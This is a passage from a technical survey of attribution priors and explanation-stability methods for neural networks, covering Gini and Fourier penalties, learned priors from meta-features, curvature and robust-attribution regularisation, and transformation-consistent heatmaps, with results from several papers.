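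These results suggest that the gain came from the biological information in the graph, and that the network benefited from it only when the attribution method was good. Some doubt remains, because ten retrainings can miss a small effect, and these were not fully independent, since all ten used the same 218 patients. But adding the same graph to a linear model also improved its predictions substantially, which suggests that the graph holds useful information about this task.

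The explanations changed even more than the predictions. In the preprint, Erion and colleagues tested whether each network's most important genes were concentrated in known biological pathways. They found 155 such pathways for the network with the penalty and two for the ordinary one. This is weaker evidence that the first network learned better biology than it seems, because genes in the same pathway tend to interact. A penalty that spreads attribution among interacting genes will therefore tend to highlight whole pathways whatever the network has learned. Erion and colleagues describe the result as expected for this reason.

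### A Gini penalty for patient records

The standard way to make a model rely on few features is an L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values. Erion and colleagues argue that this penalty doesn't measure sparsity well. With four features, attributions of (1, 0, 0, 0) have an L1 penalty of 1, while attributions of 0.125 on all four have a penalty of only 0.5. The second model gets the lower penalty even though it uses every feature, because its attributions are small.

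The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, depends only on each feature's share of the total. For $p$ features it is

$$G = \frac{1}{2pS}\sum_{i,j}|\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j|, \qquad \Omega_{\text{sparse}} = -2G$$

Here $S$ is the total of all the $\bar\phi_i$, and the sum in the formula counts every pair of features in both orders. For the values (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum has six differences of 1, so $G = 6/(2\times4\times1) = 0.75$. Four equal values give $G = 0$. The maximum of $G$ is $1-1/p$, which is 0.75 for four features and about 0.99 for the 118 in the experiment below.

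Erion and colleagues print this formula with $n$ in the denominator instead of $p$, but elsewhere in their paper $n$ is the number of samples. With 100 patients, the printed formula, read literally, would give (1, 0, 0, 0) a coefficient of 0.03. The error doesn't undermine the method, because both numbers stay fixed during training and swapping them only rescales $\lambda$. But anyone who uses the printed formula to report sparsity will get wrong values.

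The data came from a US health survey of about 13,000 people, with 35 measurements such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, which became 118 features after encoding. The network had to predict who would be alive ten years later. To simulate a shortage of data, Erion and colleagues trained on 100 patients, tuned $\lambda$ on another 100 and tested on everyone else, repeating this 200 times with new draws. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died.

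The Gini penalty on expected gradients gave the best predictions and the sparsest models in the main comparison. The table gives the t statistic for its lead in prediction over some of the alternatives. A larger value means the lead was more consistent across the 200 draws, but the lead itself is not necessarily larger.

| Alternative | t statistic |
|---|---|
| L1 on all the network's weights | 4.3 |
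| Sparse group lasso on all weights | 5.5 |
| Sparse group lasso on the first layer | 8.1 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 |
| Gini on plain gradients | 15.1 |
| L1 on plain gradients | 18.3 |
| No penalty | 22.2 |

The sparse group lasso penalises all the weights attached to a feature together, so that whole features drop out. In the lower rows, replacing either part of the method made predictions worse, whether it was Gini with L1 or expected gradients with plain gradients.

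The closest competitor to the Gini penalty was an L1 penalty on the weights (first row), a very old technique that takes little compute and doesn't use attributions. A t statistic of 4.3 over 200 paired draws means that the Gini penalty's average lead was about 0.3 standard deviations of the difference between the two methods. If those differences are roughly normal, the Gini penalty won in about 62% of draws. The lead is real, but someone with a single set of 100 patients could easily see the opposite result. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment, the Gini penalty again gave better predictions than no penalty.

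### A Fourier penalty for DNA

*Fourier-transform-based attribution priors* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) studies networks that predict whether particular proteins bind to a stretch of DNA. These proteins recognise motifs, short patterns of roughly 6 to 20 letters, and the rest of the sequence is mostly background. An ideal attribution would have a few bumps, each about as wide as a motif, and be flat elsewhere. The attributions of ordinary networks are much noisier, and two networks that differ only in their random starting point can highlight different places.

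The penalty works as follows:

1. The program computes the input gradient at each position and smooths it slightly.
2. A Fourier transform splits the result into waves. Component $i$ completes $i$ cycles over the length of the sequence.
3. The program divides the sizes of the components by their sum, giving shares $\hat m_i$.
4. The penalty is $1-\sum_i w_i\hat m_i$, where $w_i = 1$ up to a limit $T$ and $w_i = 1/(1+(i-T)^s)$ above it.

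The limit $T$ corresponds to the shortest plausible motif, 6 to 7 letters. In a sequence of 1,000 letters, component 150 repeats every 6.7 letters. Tseng and colleagues set $s$ to 0.2, so the weight drops to 1/2 just above the limit and then falls slowly, to 1/3 at 32 components above it. If half of a map lies below the limit and half lies 32 components above it, the penalty is $1-(0.5+0.5/3)$, or 1/3. A map with nothing above the limit has a penalty of 0, regardless of how many motifs it highlights or where they are.

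Tseng and colleagues tested the penalty on four datasets, with binary classifiers and with networks that predicted a detailed binding profile. For the binary classifiers, the best accuracy among 30 random starts rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. On all the datasets, attributions became more similar between networks from different random starts, by 21% to 63% for the binary classifiers and by 6% to 22% for the profile networks. Smoother maps may resemble one another more just because they are smooth, so better evidence comes from artificial sequences in which the positions of the motifs were known. In these sequences, the share of attribution that fell on motifs rose from 22% to 66%. They computed the attributions with DeepSHAP, whereas the penalty applied to input gradients, so the effect was not confined to the penalised method.

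One of their experiments shows how an indirect penalty can weaken a shortcut without anyone identifying it. Regulatory DNA often contains more of the letters G and C than other DNA, so a network can do fairly well by counting them. In artificial data with this bias, the network trained with the penalty relied less on counting. The penalty probably worked because this shortcut happens to produce rough attributions. A network that counts letters gives positive attributions to every G and C and negative ones to every A and T. These letters alternate irregularly, so the attributions jump up and down between positions, which raises the penalty. Motifs of the expected width don't cause these jumps.

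Tseng and colleagues also tried the total-variation and sparsity penalties on one of their datasets. With all the penalties set to a similar scale, the attributions matched the experimentally measured binding regions about equally well, but the two older penalties gave significantly worse predictions than the Fourier one. The total-variation penalty was even worse than no penalty at all. They then tuned $\lambda$ for the two older penalties to recover their predictions:

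| Penalty | Prediction loss, after tuning (lower is better) | Match with binding regions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.268 | 0.601 |
| Sparsity | 0.269 | 0.597 |
| Fourier, not tuned | 0.262 | 0.616 |

Without any penalty, the match was 0.595, so tuning had removed nearly all the benefit of the two older penalties. Tseng and colleagues explain this by how the penalties treat motifs. Total variation penalizes each step up from background to motif and each step back down, so the penalty for three separate motifs is three times that for one. The sparsity penalty is lowest when a single letter has all the attribution. Both therefore push the network to ignore real motifs. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Erion and colleagues, since Tseng and colleagues trained with plain input gradients, which had also performed poorly in the earlier experiments.

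Ordinary weight decay (a penalty on the squares of the weights) gave better predictions than the Fourier penalty and is simpler, so it suits someone who needs only predictions. But it lowered the match with binding regions to 0.585, below that of a network trained with neither penalty. On these data, the Fourier penalty is useful because it improves the explanations without reducing accuracy.

### Learning the prior from data about the features

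All these penalties require someone to know what good attributions look like. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, let the program learn part of this. They start from meta-features, which are facts about the features rather than the patients. A gene's meta-features might include how often it mutates in cancer or how many other genes it interacts with. A researcher may suspect that these facts relate to a gene's importance without knowing how.

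Their method trains two networks together. The prediction network $f$ does the task. A small prior network $g$ takes the meta-features of one feature and predicts how important that feature is. The objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\;\frac1n\sum_{x,y}\mathcal L(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_x\lVert\Phi(f,x)-G(M)\rVert_1$$

where $M$ is the table of meta-features, with one row per feature, and $G(M)$ is the list of importances that $g$ predicts from it. Training alternates between one step on $f$ and one step on $g$. The prior network learns which kinds of genes the prediction network uses, and the prediction network shifts its attributions towards genes of those kinds. Since $g$ has only a handful of hidden units, it can't memorise an importance for each gene and has to find a general rule.

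$G(M)$ gives each feature the same target for every patient, so the method suits tabular data, where a column always means the same thing. Weinberger and colleagues note that it may not make sense for images, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

They tested it on two medical tasks. The first was to predict levels of amyloid-β, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 brain samples. The second was to predict the response of 217 leukaemia patients to the drug dasatinib. The table shows the mean squared error over five splits of the data, with standard errors.

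| Method | Alzheimer's | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.938 ± 0.106 |
| L1 on the weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.838 ± 0.070 |
| Meta-features as extra inputs | 1.059 ± 0.24 | 1.158 ± 0.117 |
| Learned prior, random meta-features | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.915 ± 0.079 |
| Learned prior, real meta-features | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.786 ± 0.065 |

The learned prior had the lowest error on both tasks. Replacing the meta-features with random numbers removed most or all of the gain, as the random graph had done for Erion and colleagues, so the content of the meta-features seems to matter. The evidence is still thin, because there were only five splits and the differences are about as large as the standard errors or smaller. On the leukaemia task, the L1 penalty alone achieved about two thirds of the learned prior's improvement, although Weinberger and colleagues describe the gains from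 ordinary regularisation as far smaller.

A third test used artificial data with two informative features, up to 1,000 irrelevant ones and only 200 training points. The learned prior kept accuracy much higher as the number of irrelevant features grew. The meta-features were each feature's mean and standard deviation, and all the irrelevant features came from the same distribution, so they were easy to tell apart from the two informative ones.

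The method's prior network can itself be explained. When Weinberger and colleagues applied expected gradients to it on the leukaemia task, they found that a gene's high predicted importance came mostly from its number of connections and, for a few genes, from mutations. A biologist can check a rule like this much more easily than a list of thousands of attributions.

### Biology and medicine since 2025

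Rough attributions are still a problem in genomics. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a review, explains that training rewards accurate predictions and not local smoothness, so a network can predict well on new sequences and still have unstable gradients. The review also describes noise unrelated to what the network has learned. A DNA letter enters the network as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, but the gradient also measures the effect of changes after which these numbers would no longer represent a letter. Statistical corrections can reduce this noise after training. A penalty that smooths it away during training would improve the attribution map without changing how the network treats any real sequence.

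Expected gradients are now commonly used to explain trained models. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* (2026) uses them this way rather than as a training penalty, with ten shuffled copies of each sequence as references. *AttnGen* (2026), which classifies genomic sequences, uses importance scores during training, but takes them from an attention mechanism because gradients would require extra backward passes and could make optimisation unstable.

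*Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) uses saliency-guided training, which needs no annotation. At each step, the method treats the pixels with the smallest gradients as unimportant. It masks them and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the masked and original images, so the network learns to do without them. The method shares an aim with the Gini penalty, but it acts on the network's outputs and doesn't require differentiating a gradient.

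Other recent work replaces general properties such as smoothness with more specific knowledge. *Learning To Focus* (2026) uses a segmentation model to outline the relevant anatomy and trains a classifier so that its heatmaps follow the outline. The classifier outperformed an ordinarily trained one with all four heatmap methods tested. But the segmentation model often fails when a lesion has faint edges or when hair and ruler marks clutter a photograph of skin, and the classifier then learns from a wrong outline. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) predicts medical outcomes and penalises attributions to features that a causal graph marks as non-causal. Neither method has people annotate individual examples, but both specify which features should matter, so they are closer to direct supervision.

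### When smoothness is a belief about the task

Total variation is an old tool in image processing, and some of its uses are based on a plain fact about what the image shows. *A Total Variation Regularized Framework for Epilepsy-Related MRI Image Segmentation* (2025) applies it to the predicted outline of a lesion in a brain scan. A lesion is a connected piece of tissue, so scattered single points in the prediction are probably errors, and the penalty made separate clean-up steps mostly unnecessary. Doctors' outlines can confirm whether the smoother prediction is right. Applying the penalty to attributions is based on a belief about how a classifier should use pixels, and there is usually no comparable reference for checking that belief.

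That belief can be false. A doctor may recognise a fracture by a thin dark line, and total variation penalises a thin line more than a compact patch of the same area. A network that uses the right evidence would be penalised more than one that relies on a blurry region around it. In the DNA results, assuming that attributions should be smooth hurt when "smooth" meant few steps between motif and background, but helped when it meant no bumps narrower than a motif. Tseng and colleagues took the second meaning from biology.

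One reasonable test of a belief is whether the penalty improves predictions on new data while a scrambled version does not. The gene graph passes this test, but the image penalty has not, since accuracy on clean images fell for all three image collections. Some loss was likely because the rule for choosing $\lambda$ selected the smoothest acceptable maps rather than the best predictions. Erion and colleagues describe no image control like the random graph, such as a penalty that links randomly chosen pixels. Their results on noisy images support the narrower belief that single-pixel cues are unreliable if the camera is noisy. Someone who expects noisy images may accept a small loss of accuracy on clean ones.

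Sparsity is harder to judge by this test. With 100 patients and 118 features, almost any restriction on the model reduces overfitting, as the good result for L1 shows, so better predictions don't prove that only a few measurements affect survival. A hospital might still want a sparse model because such a model needs fewer laboratory tests.

Sparse maps can also arise without any penalty on attributions. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) instead penalises the total variation of the classifier's output as the input changes. In its experiments with small networks, the penalty raised a standard sparsity score for the heatmaps from about 0.12 to 0.22.

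Erion and colleagues' evidence that smoother image maps are better explanations is mainly visual. They show maps for five randomly selected test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and observe that the smoother ones often follow the object's structure more closely. People find smooth maps easier to read, but an accurate map of a network that relies on scattered pixels will be scattered. Viewers also can't tell from the maps which network predicts better.

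## Explanations that stay stable under small input changes

A stability penalty compares the explanations of similar inputs, such as a photograph and a slightly noisier copy, whereas the total-variation penalty compares neighbouring pixels within one heatmap. A model can satisfy either one and fail the other. A linear model whose weights alternate between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel has very rough gradient explanations, but they are perfectly stable because the gradient is the same for every input. The function $\sin(10(x_1+x_2))$ has perfectly smooth explanations because its two inputs always have equal gradients, but both gradients change from 10 to −10 as $x_1+x_2$ rises from 0 to about 0.31.

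An input change too small for a person to notice can substantially alter an ordinary network's explanation without changing its prediction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, give the example of a pathology model that finds a tumour in an image. If two images look identical, a doctor would expect the same tissue to account for the prediction in both. They also point out that a stable attribution isn't necessarily correct. A model that always relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of its scans can have very stable explanations.

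### Penalising the size of the input gradient

The oldest penalty in this family is the one Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992 with double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived it with cross-entropy in place of the original squared error:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_n \Big(\mathcal L(x_n,y_n;\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal L(x_n,y_n;\theta)\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

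The second term sums the squared rates at which the loss changes with each input feature. These rates form the gradient, and a small input change $\delta$ alters the loss by at most about the gradient's length times the length of $\delta$. If the gradient has length 3, a change of length 0.1 can raise the loss by about 0.3. Shrinking the gradient's length to 0.5 reduces this to 0.05.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on three datasets of small images of digits and letters, using adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. They compared it with adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training data. Against examples made to fool other networks, the penalised networks were the most accurate when the changes were large, but adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for changes up to the size used in training. The penalised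 networks remained vulnerable to examples made specifically for them. On house-number photographs, combining the two defences worked best against such examples.

The penalised networks' mistakes also made more sense to people. In a small pilot study, 11 participants looked at images of digits that had been altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. For handwritten digits, they found that answer the most plausible for 16.4% of the images made to fool penalised networks, against 2.0% for ordinary networks. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Fooling a penalised network often required making the image look like another digit. The differences in how often participants judged a mistake unreasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. Ross and Doshi-Velez also thought the penalised networks' gradient maps looked more interpretable, but made no quantitative claim about this.

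### Why curvature governs stability

Shrinking a gradient does not stabilize its direction. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so a small gradient that reverses direction looks as unstable as a large one that does. How much the gradient changes between two inputs depends on the function's curvature.

The gradient of $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2+5x_1x_2$ at (0, 0) is (3, 1), so $x_1$ is the more important feature. At (0.5, 0) the gradient is (3, 3.5), so $x_2$ is more important. The ranking changes because the product term makes the effect of each feature depend on the value of the other.

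The Hessian $\mathbf H$ collects all these effects in a matrix. Its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which the gradient for feature $i$ changes with feature $j$. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, add up these changes along a path from $x$ to $x'$. For a straight path, the result is

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert \;\le\; \mathbf H^{*}\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

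where $\mathbf H^{*}$ is an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the Hessian has two entries of 5 and two of 0, so its norm is about 7.1. The bound for a step of 0.5 is about 3.5, and the gradient actually moved by 2.5.

A direct remedy is to add the squared norm of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing the whole matrix takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a 32 by 32 colour image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the squared norm by drawing a random vector $v$ with independent standard normal entries, computing $\mathbf Hv$ and squaring its length. In the example, $\mathbf Hv=(5v_2,5v_1)$, so the squared length is $25(v_1^2+v_2^2)$, which averages 50, the squared norm of $\mathbf H$. A few random vectors per batch are therefore enough, for the same reason that expected gradients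 can work with one draw per step.

Their bound on the Hessian of a whole network also depends on the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function, which suggests two methods that need less computation. One is weight decay. The other replaces ReLU with softplus, $\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, which rounds off ReLU's kink at zero. The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, which is 2.5 for $\beta=10$ and 0.25 for $\beta=1$. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and this maximum grows without limit.

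Dombrowski and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the images with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the input range. The noise lowered accuracy slightly but changed the explanations of an ordinary network considerably. Each of the three methods made the explanations of clean and noisy images more similar, and combining all three worked best. The test used random noise, which is milder than the worst case the bound covers.

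*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) penalises only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, which measures curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. Dombrowski and colleagues' penalty acts on all directions.

Taken to the extreme, any curvature penalty produces a linear model, whose gradient explanation is the same for every image, wherever the object is.

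### Robust attribution regularisation

Chen, Wu and colleagues penalise the worst case in a neighbourhood of each training example. They use integrated gradients in an unusual way. The function they explain is the loss, and the reference is the training example $x$ itself, so the attributions divide up the change in loss between $x$ and a nearby input $x'$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}\lVert \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\rVert_1\Big]$$

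$N(x,\varepsilon)$ contains the inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and the double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute values. By completeness, the attributions themselves add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. The sum of their absolute values is at least as large as the size of that total, so

$$\ell(x)+\max_{x'}\lVert \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\rVert_1\;\ge\;\max_{x'}\ell(x')$$

With $\lambda=1$, the objective is therefore an upper bound on the worst loss in the neighbourhood, so lowering it protects the predictions as well as the attributions.

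The two sides differ when attributions cancel. Suppose that moving from $x$ to $x'$ raises the loss by only 0.1 because one feature contributes 0.6 and another −0.5. The absolute values sum to 1.1, so the penalty discourages these large, opposite contributions even though the loss hardly changes.

If we replace the sum of absolute values with the plain sum and set $\lambda=1$, the penalty becomes the largest rise in loss, and the objective becomes $\max_{x'}\ell(x')$. This is the adversarial training objective that Madry and colleagues proposed, which searches for the nearby input with the highest loss at every step and trains on it. Adversarial training is a weak form of attribution regularisation because it ignores changes in attribution that cancel in the sum.

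For a one-layer model the distinction disappears. Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that the version with absolute values also reduces to adversarial training under these conditions:

- The loss is $g(-y\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $y$ is 1 or −1 and $g$ is differentiable, non-decreasing and convex.
- $\lambda$ is 1.
- Each feature can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others.

The most harmful change then moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so no attribution is negative and the attributions don't cancel each other. Convexity ensures that the loss can rise by at least as much as it can fall. Deep networks do not meet these conditions.

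The program also reduces to the input-gradient penalty if it approximates the integral with the single gradient at $x$, squares the sum of absolute values and limits $x'$ to a Euclidean ball. *FAR* (2020) generalises the scheme further, with an objective that covers both adversarial training and the penalty on absolute values.

During training, the program first searches for the $x'$ with the largest attribution term, then updates the parameters with that $x'$ held fixed. Chen, Wu and colleagues tried two versions. IG-NORM is the objective above, and IG-SUM-NORM adds the attribution term to adversarial training. They altered test images to disturb the explanations without changing the predictions, and measured how many of the most important pixels remained among the most important. The table gives the average overlap for the top 100 pixels, or the top 1,000 for the flower photographs.

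| Training | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Traffic signs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.6% | 39.0% | 54.2% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 62.6% | 46.1% | 68.9% | 55.9% |
| IG-NORM | 71.4% | 59.2% | 74.8% | 64.7% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 72.5% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 66.3% |

Adversarial training alone accounts for much of the improvement, such as about four fifths on the flower dataset. The attribution term matters most on the clothing dataset. However, IG-SUM-NORM was less accurate than adversarial training on adversarial examples in three of the four datasets. On clean images, its accuracy was 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

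Training did not fully minimise the objective. On handwritten digits, the ordinary loss ended near 1 while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Deeper networks trained unstably, which Chen, Wu and colleagues link to the second derivatives.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, examined more closely how adversarial training affects explanations. They trained convolutional networks ordinarily, adversarially, and adversarially with an added smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original maps. It sits near the start of the network, where it improved stability most. The method isn't an attribution prior, because it changes the network and doesn't penalize attributions, but it has the same goal.

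They measured stability in two ways, both using altered inputs that keep the same predicted class. The input-side measure adds Gaussian noise to an image and computes the structural similarity of the two heatmaps, a standard score for how alike two pictures look. The output-side measure, relative output stability (ROS), compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's class scores $z$:

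$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\rVert}{\max(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\;\epsilon_{\min})}$$

The division in the numerator is feature by feature, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values are better, because a high value means that the explanation can change a lot while the scores barely move.

The table gives results for gradient explanations, averaged over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. Sparsity is the Gini coefficient.

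| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
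| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under input noise on all three datasets, and smoothing made them more stable still. But adversarial training also worsened ROS. Smoothing recovered some of that loss, though on these gradient maps ROS never returned to the level of ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 smoothing improved it by only 0.01.

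Part of the rise in ROS may come from its formula, which divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the network's scores. Adversarial training aims to make the scores less sensitive to input changes, which shrinks the denominator. If an ordinary network's explanation changes by 2 while its scores change by 1, ROS is 2. If adversarial training cuts these changes to 1 and 0.4, ROS rises to 2.5, even though the explanation has become steadier. Sparsity can also inflate ROS, because sparse maps contain many values near zero, and a pixel whose attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.011 adds far more to the numerator than one that goes from 1 to 1.01. The rise in ROS is therefore weaker evidence of unstable explanations than the noise test is of stable ones.

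Bhusal and colleagues also checked faithfulness by removing the top-ranked pixels and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. Compared with adversarial training alone, smoothing changed most scores only slightly, in both directions. The exception was a clear gain for gradient maps on ImageNette.

They then showed gradient maps from the two smaller datasets to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the model's classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. In a direct comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible. Yet on these datasets the smoothed networks made about twice as many errors on clean images as the ordinary ones, so the students' trust was a poor guide to accuracy.

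### Keeping the top features in place

People usually look only at the most important features in an explanation. When many attributions are nearly equal, a small overall change in the heatmap can change which features rank highest. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces R2ET, a method designed to keep this ranking stable.

In the earlier example, the gradient at (0, 0) was (3, 1), a gap of 2 in favour of $x_1$. Moving $x_1$ to 0.5 reversed the order. With $4x_1$ in place of $3x_1$, the gap would have been 3 and the same move would have given (4, 3.5), leaving $x_1$ on top. A ranking is therefore harder to reverse if the gap is larger or the curvature smaller. R2ET rewards both:

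$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L-\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_x\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\big(\phi_i(x)-\phi_j(x)\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathbb E_x\lVert \mathbf H(x)\rVert_2$$

For each input, the program ranks the features by importance. The double sum adds the gaps in importance between each of the top $k$ features and each of the others. A faster variant, R2ET-mm, compares only pairs near the cut-off, which are the most likely to swap places.

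The formula comes from a quantity that Chen, Guo and colleagues call thickness, the average gap between two features along the lines from $x$ to nearby inputs. Measuring thickness directly requires sampling many inputs, but they prove that it is at least the gap at $x$ minus a term that grows with the curvature, so the program only needs to compute values at $x$. They also prove that the objective is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which each pair of features has its own perturbation, though R2ET doesn't have to search for those perturbations.

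They tested it on three tabular datasets of personal data, two image datasets and two graph datasets, altering the inputs to disturb the feature ranking. The table shows the share of top features that stayed on top in four of these datasets.

| Training | Bank customers | COMPAS (criminal records) | CIFAR-10 | ADHD graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 84.2% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| Softplus | 95.4% | 99.5% | 67.2% | 42.5% |
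| Estimated curvature penalty | 78.4% | 82.6% | 77.1% | 58.2% |
| R2ET | 80.4% | 92.0% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| R2ET without the curvature term | 100.0% | 91.0% | 67.3% | 60.7% |
| R2ET-mm | 75.1% | 82.1% | 78.0% | 58.8% |

Some version of R2ET came first on most of the seven datasets, but the best version varied, so users would have to find out which one suits their data. On bank customers, full R2ET did worse than ordinary training, while the version without the curvature term kept every top feature in place. Chen, Guo and colleagues attribute the uneven results to R2ET maximising a substitute for thickness, which doesn't always achieve the greatest thickness. In their tests, the models with the greatest thickness had the most stable rankings. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023), a later paper on R2ET, again found thickness a strong indicator of stability on seven datasets.

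### Stability from the learning rate

Training can also make explanations more stable without an added penalty. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) did this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* by raising the learning rate, the size of each parameter update. Large updates overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training tends to end where the loss changes gently with the parameters. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that this flatness carries over to the inputs and lowers the largest curvature there.

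They compared the approach with several others on ImageNette. To measure sensitivity, they searched for the small input change that most changes the direction of the gradient explanation, while discouraging changes to the model's output. The score is 0 if the direction stays the same and approaches 2 if it reverses.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B accuracy | ViT-B sensitivity |
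|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The input-gradient penalty made the direction of the explanations much steadier, although its formula acts only on their size. It also gave the best accuracy, but training took about four times as long as with the large learning rate. The ResNet-50 with softplus swapped in afterwards had perfectly stable explanations, but its accuracy on ten classes was no better than chance.

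The accuracy gains call for some caution because the baseline is weak enough that almost any change could help. The ordinary ResNet-50 here reached 77% on ImageNette, while Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller network, reached 96.3%, though the training set-ups differ. Mehrpanah and colleagues have not yet tested the method on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers.

The benefit also often did not extend to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights. Softmax makes these weights sum to one, and the more concentrated they can become, the further a small input change can shift them. Large learning rates make attention more concentrated, which can make these explanations less stable even as gradient explanations improve. Replacing softmax with an unnormalised form of attention restored the benefit with some activation functions, but the modified network can't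 reuse pretrained weights.

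## Explanations that follow image transformations

If someone mirrors a photograph of a person in jeans, the legs move to the other side of the picture, and a heatmap for the label "jeans" should move with them. This is transformation consistency. For an image $I$ with heatmap $g(I)$ and a transformation $T$, the condition is

$$T(g(I)) = g(T(I))$$

Mathematicians call this property equivariance. The predicted label should instead be invariant, meaning that it stays the same after the flip.

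Data augmentation, which trains a network on transformed copies of images under their original labels, encourages only the second property. Suppose a heatmap has three cells in a row with the values 6, 3 and 0, and the class score is their average, 3. The flipped heatmap is 0, 3, 6. If the network instead produces 3, 3, 3 for the flipped photograph, the class score is still 3, so a loss on the label alone doesn't penalize the mismatch. A penalty on the mean squared difference between the flipped heatmap and the network's heatmap does, since that difference is $(9+0+9)/3 = 6$.

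### When invariant predictions are enough

If a network's output were exactly invariant, its gradient maps would follow the image automatically. Let $P$ be the matrix that rearranges the pixels, so that $f(Px)=f(x)$ for every image $x$. Differentiating both sides gives $P^T\nabla f(Px)=\nabla f(x)$. Because $P$ only rearranges pixels, multiplying by $P$ cancels $P^T$:

$$\nabla f(Px)=P\,\nabla f(x)$$

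*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) proves this and similar results for other attribution methods. Methods that compare the input with a reference also need a reference that the transformation leaves unchanged, such as a black image. Gradient SHAP uses random references, like expected gradients, and its explanations did not follow the transformation even when the network was exactly invariant.

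Real networks are usually only approximately invariant, which may not be enough to make their attributions follow a transformation of the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained convolutional networks on randomly shifted clothing images and heart recordings. The predictions became almost invariant to shifts, but the attributions often did not shift with the input. This can happen because a function's slope can change a lot while its value hardly changes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

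It is also possible to correct the explanation and leave the network alone. For a flip, one can average the heatmap of the original with the flipped-back heatmap of the mirrored image:

$$\bar g(I)=\tfrac12\big[g(I)+T(g(T(I)))\big]$$

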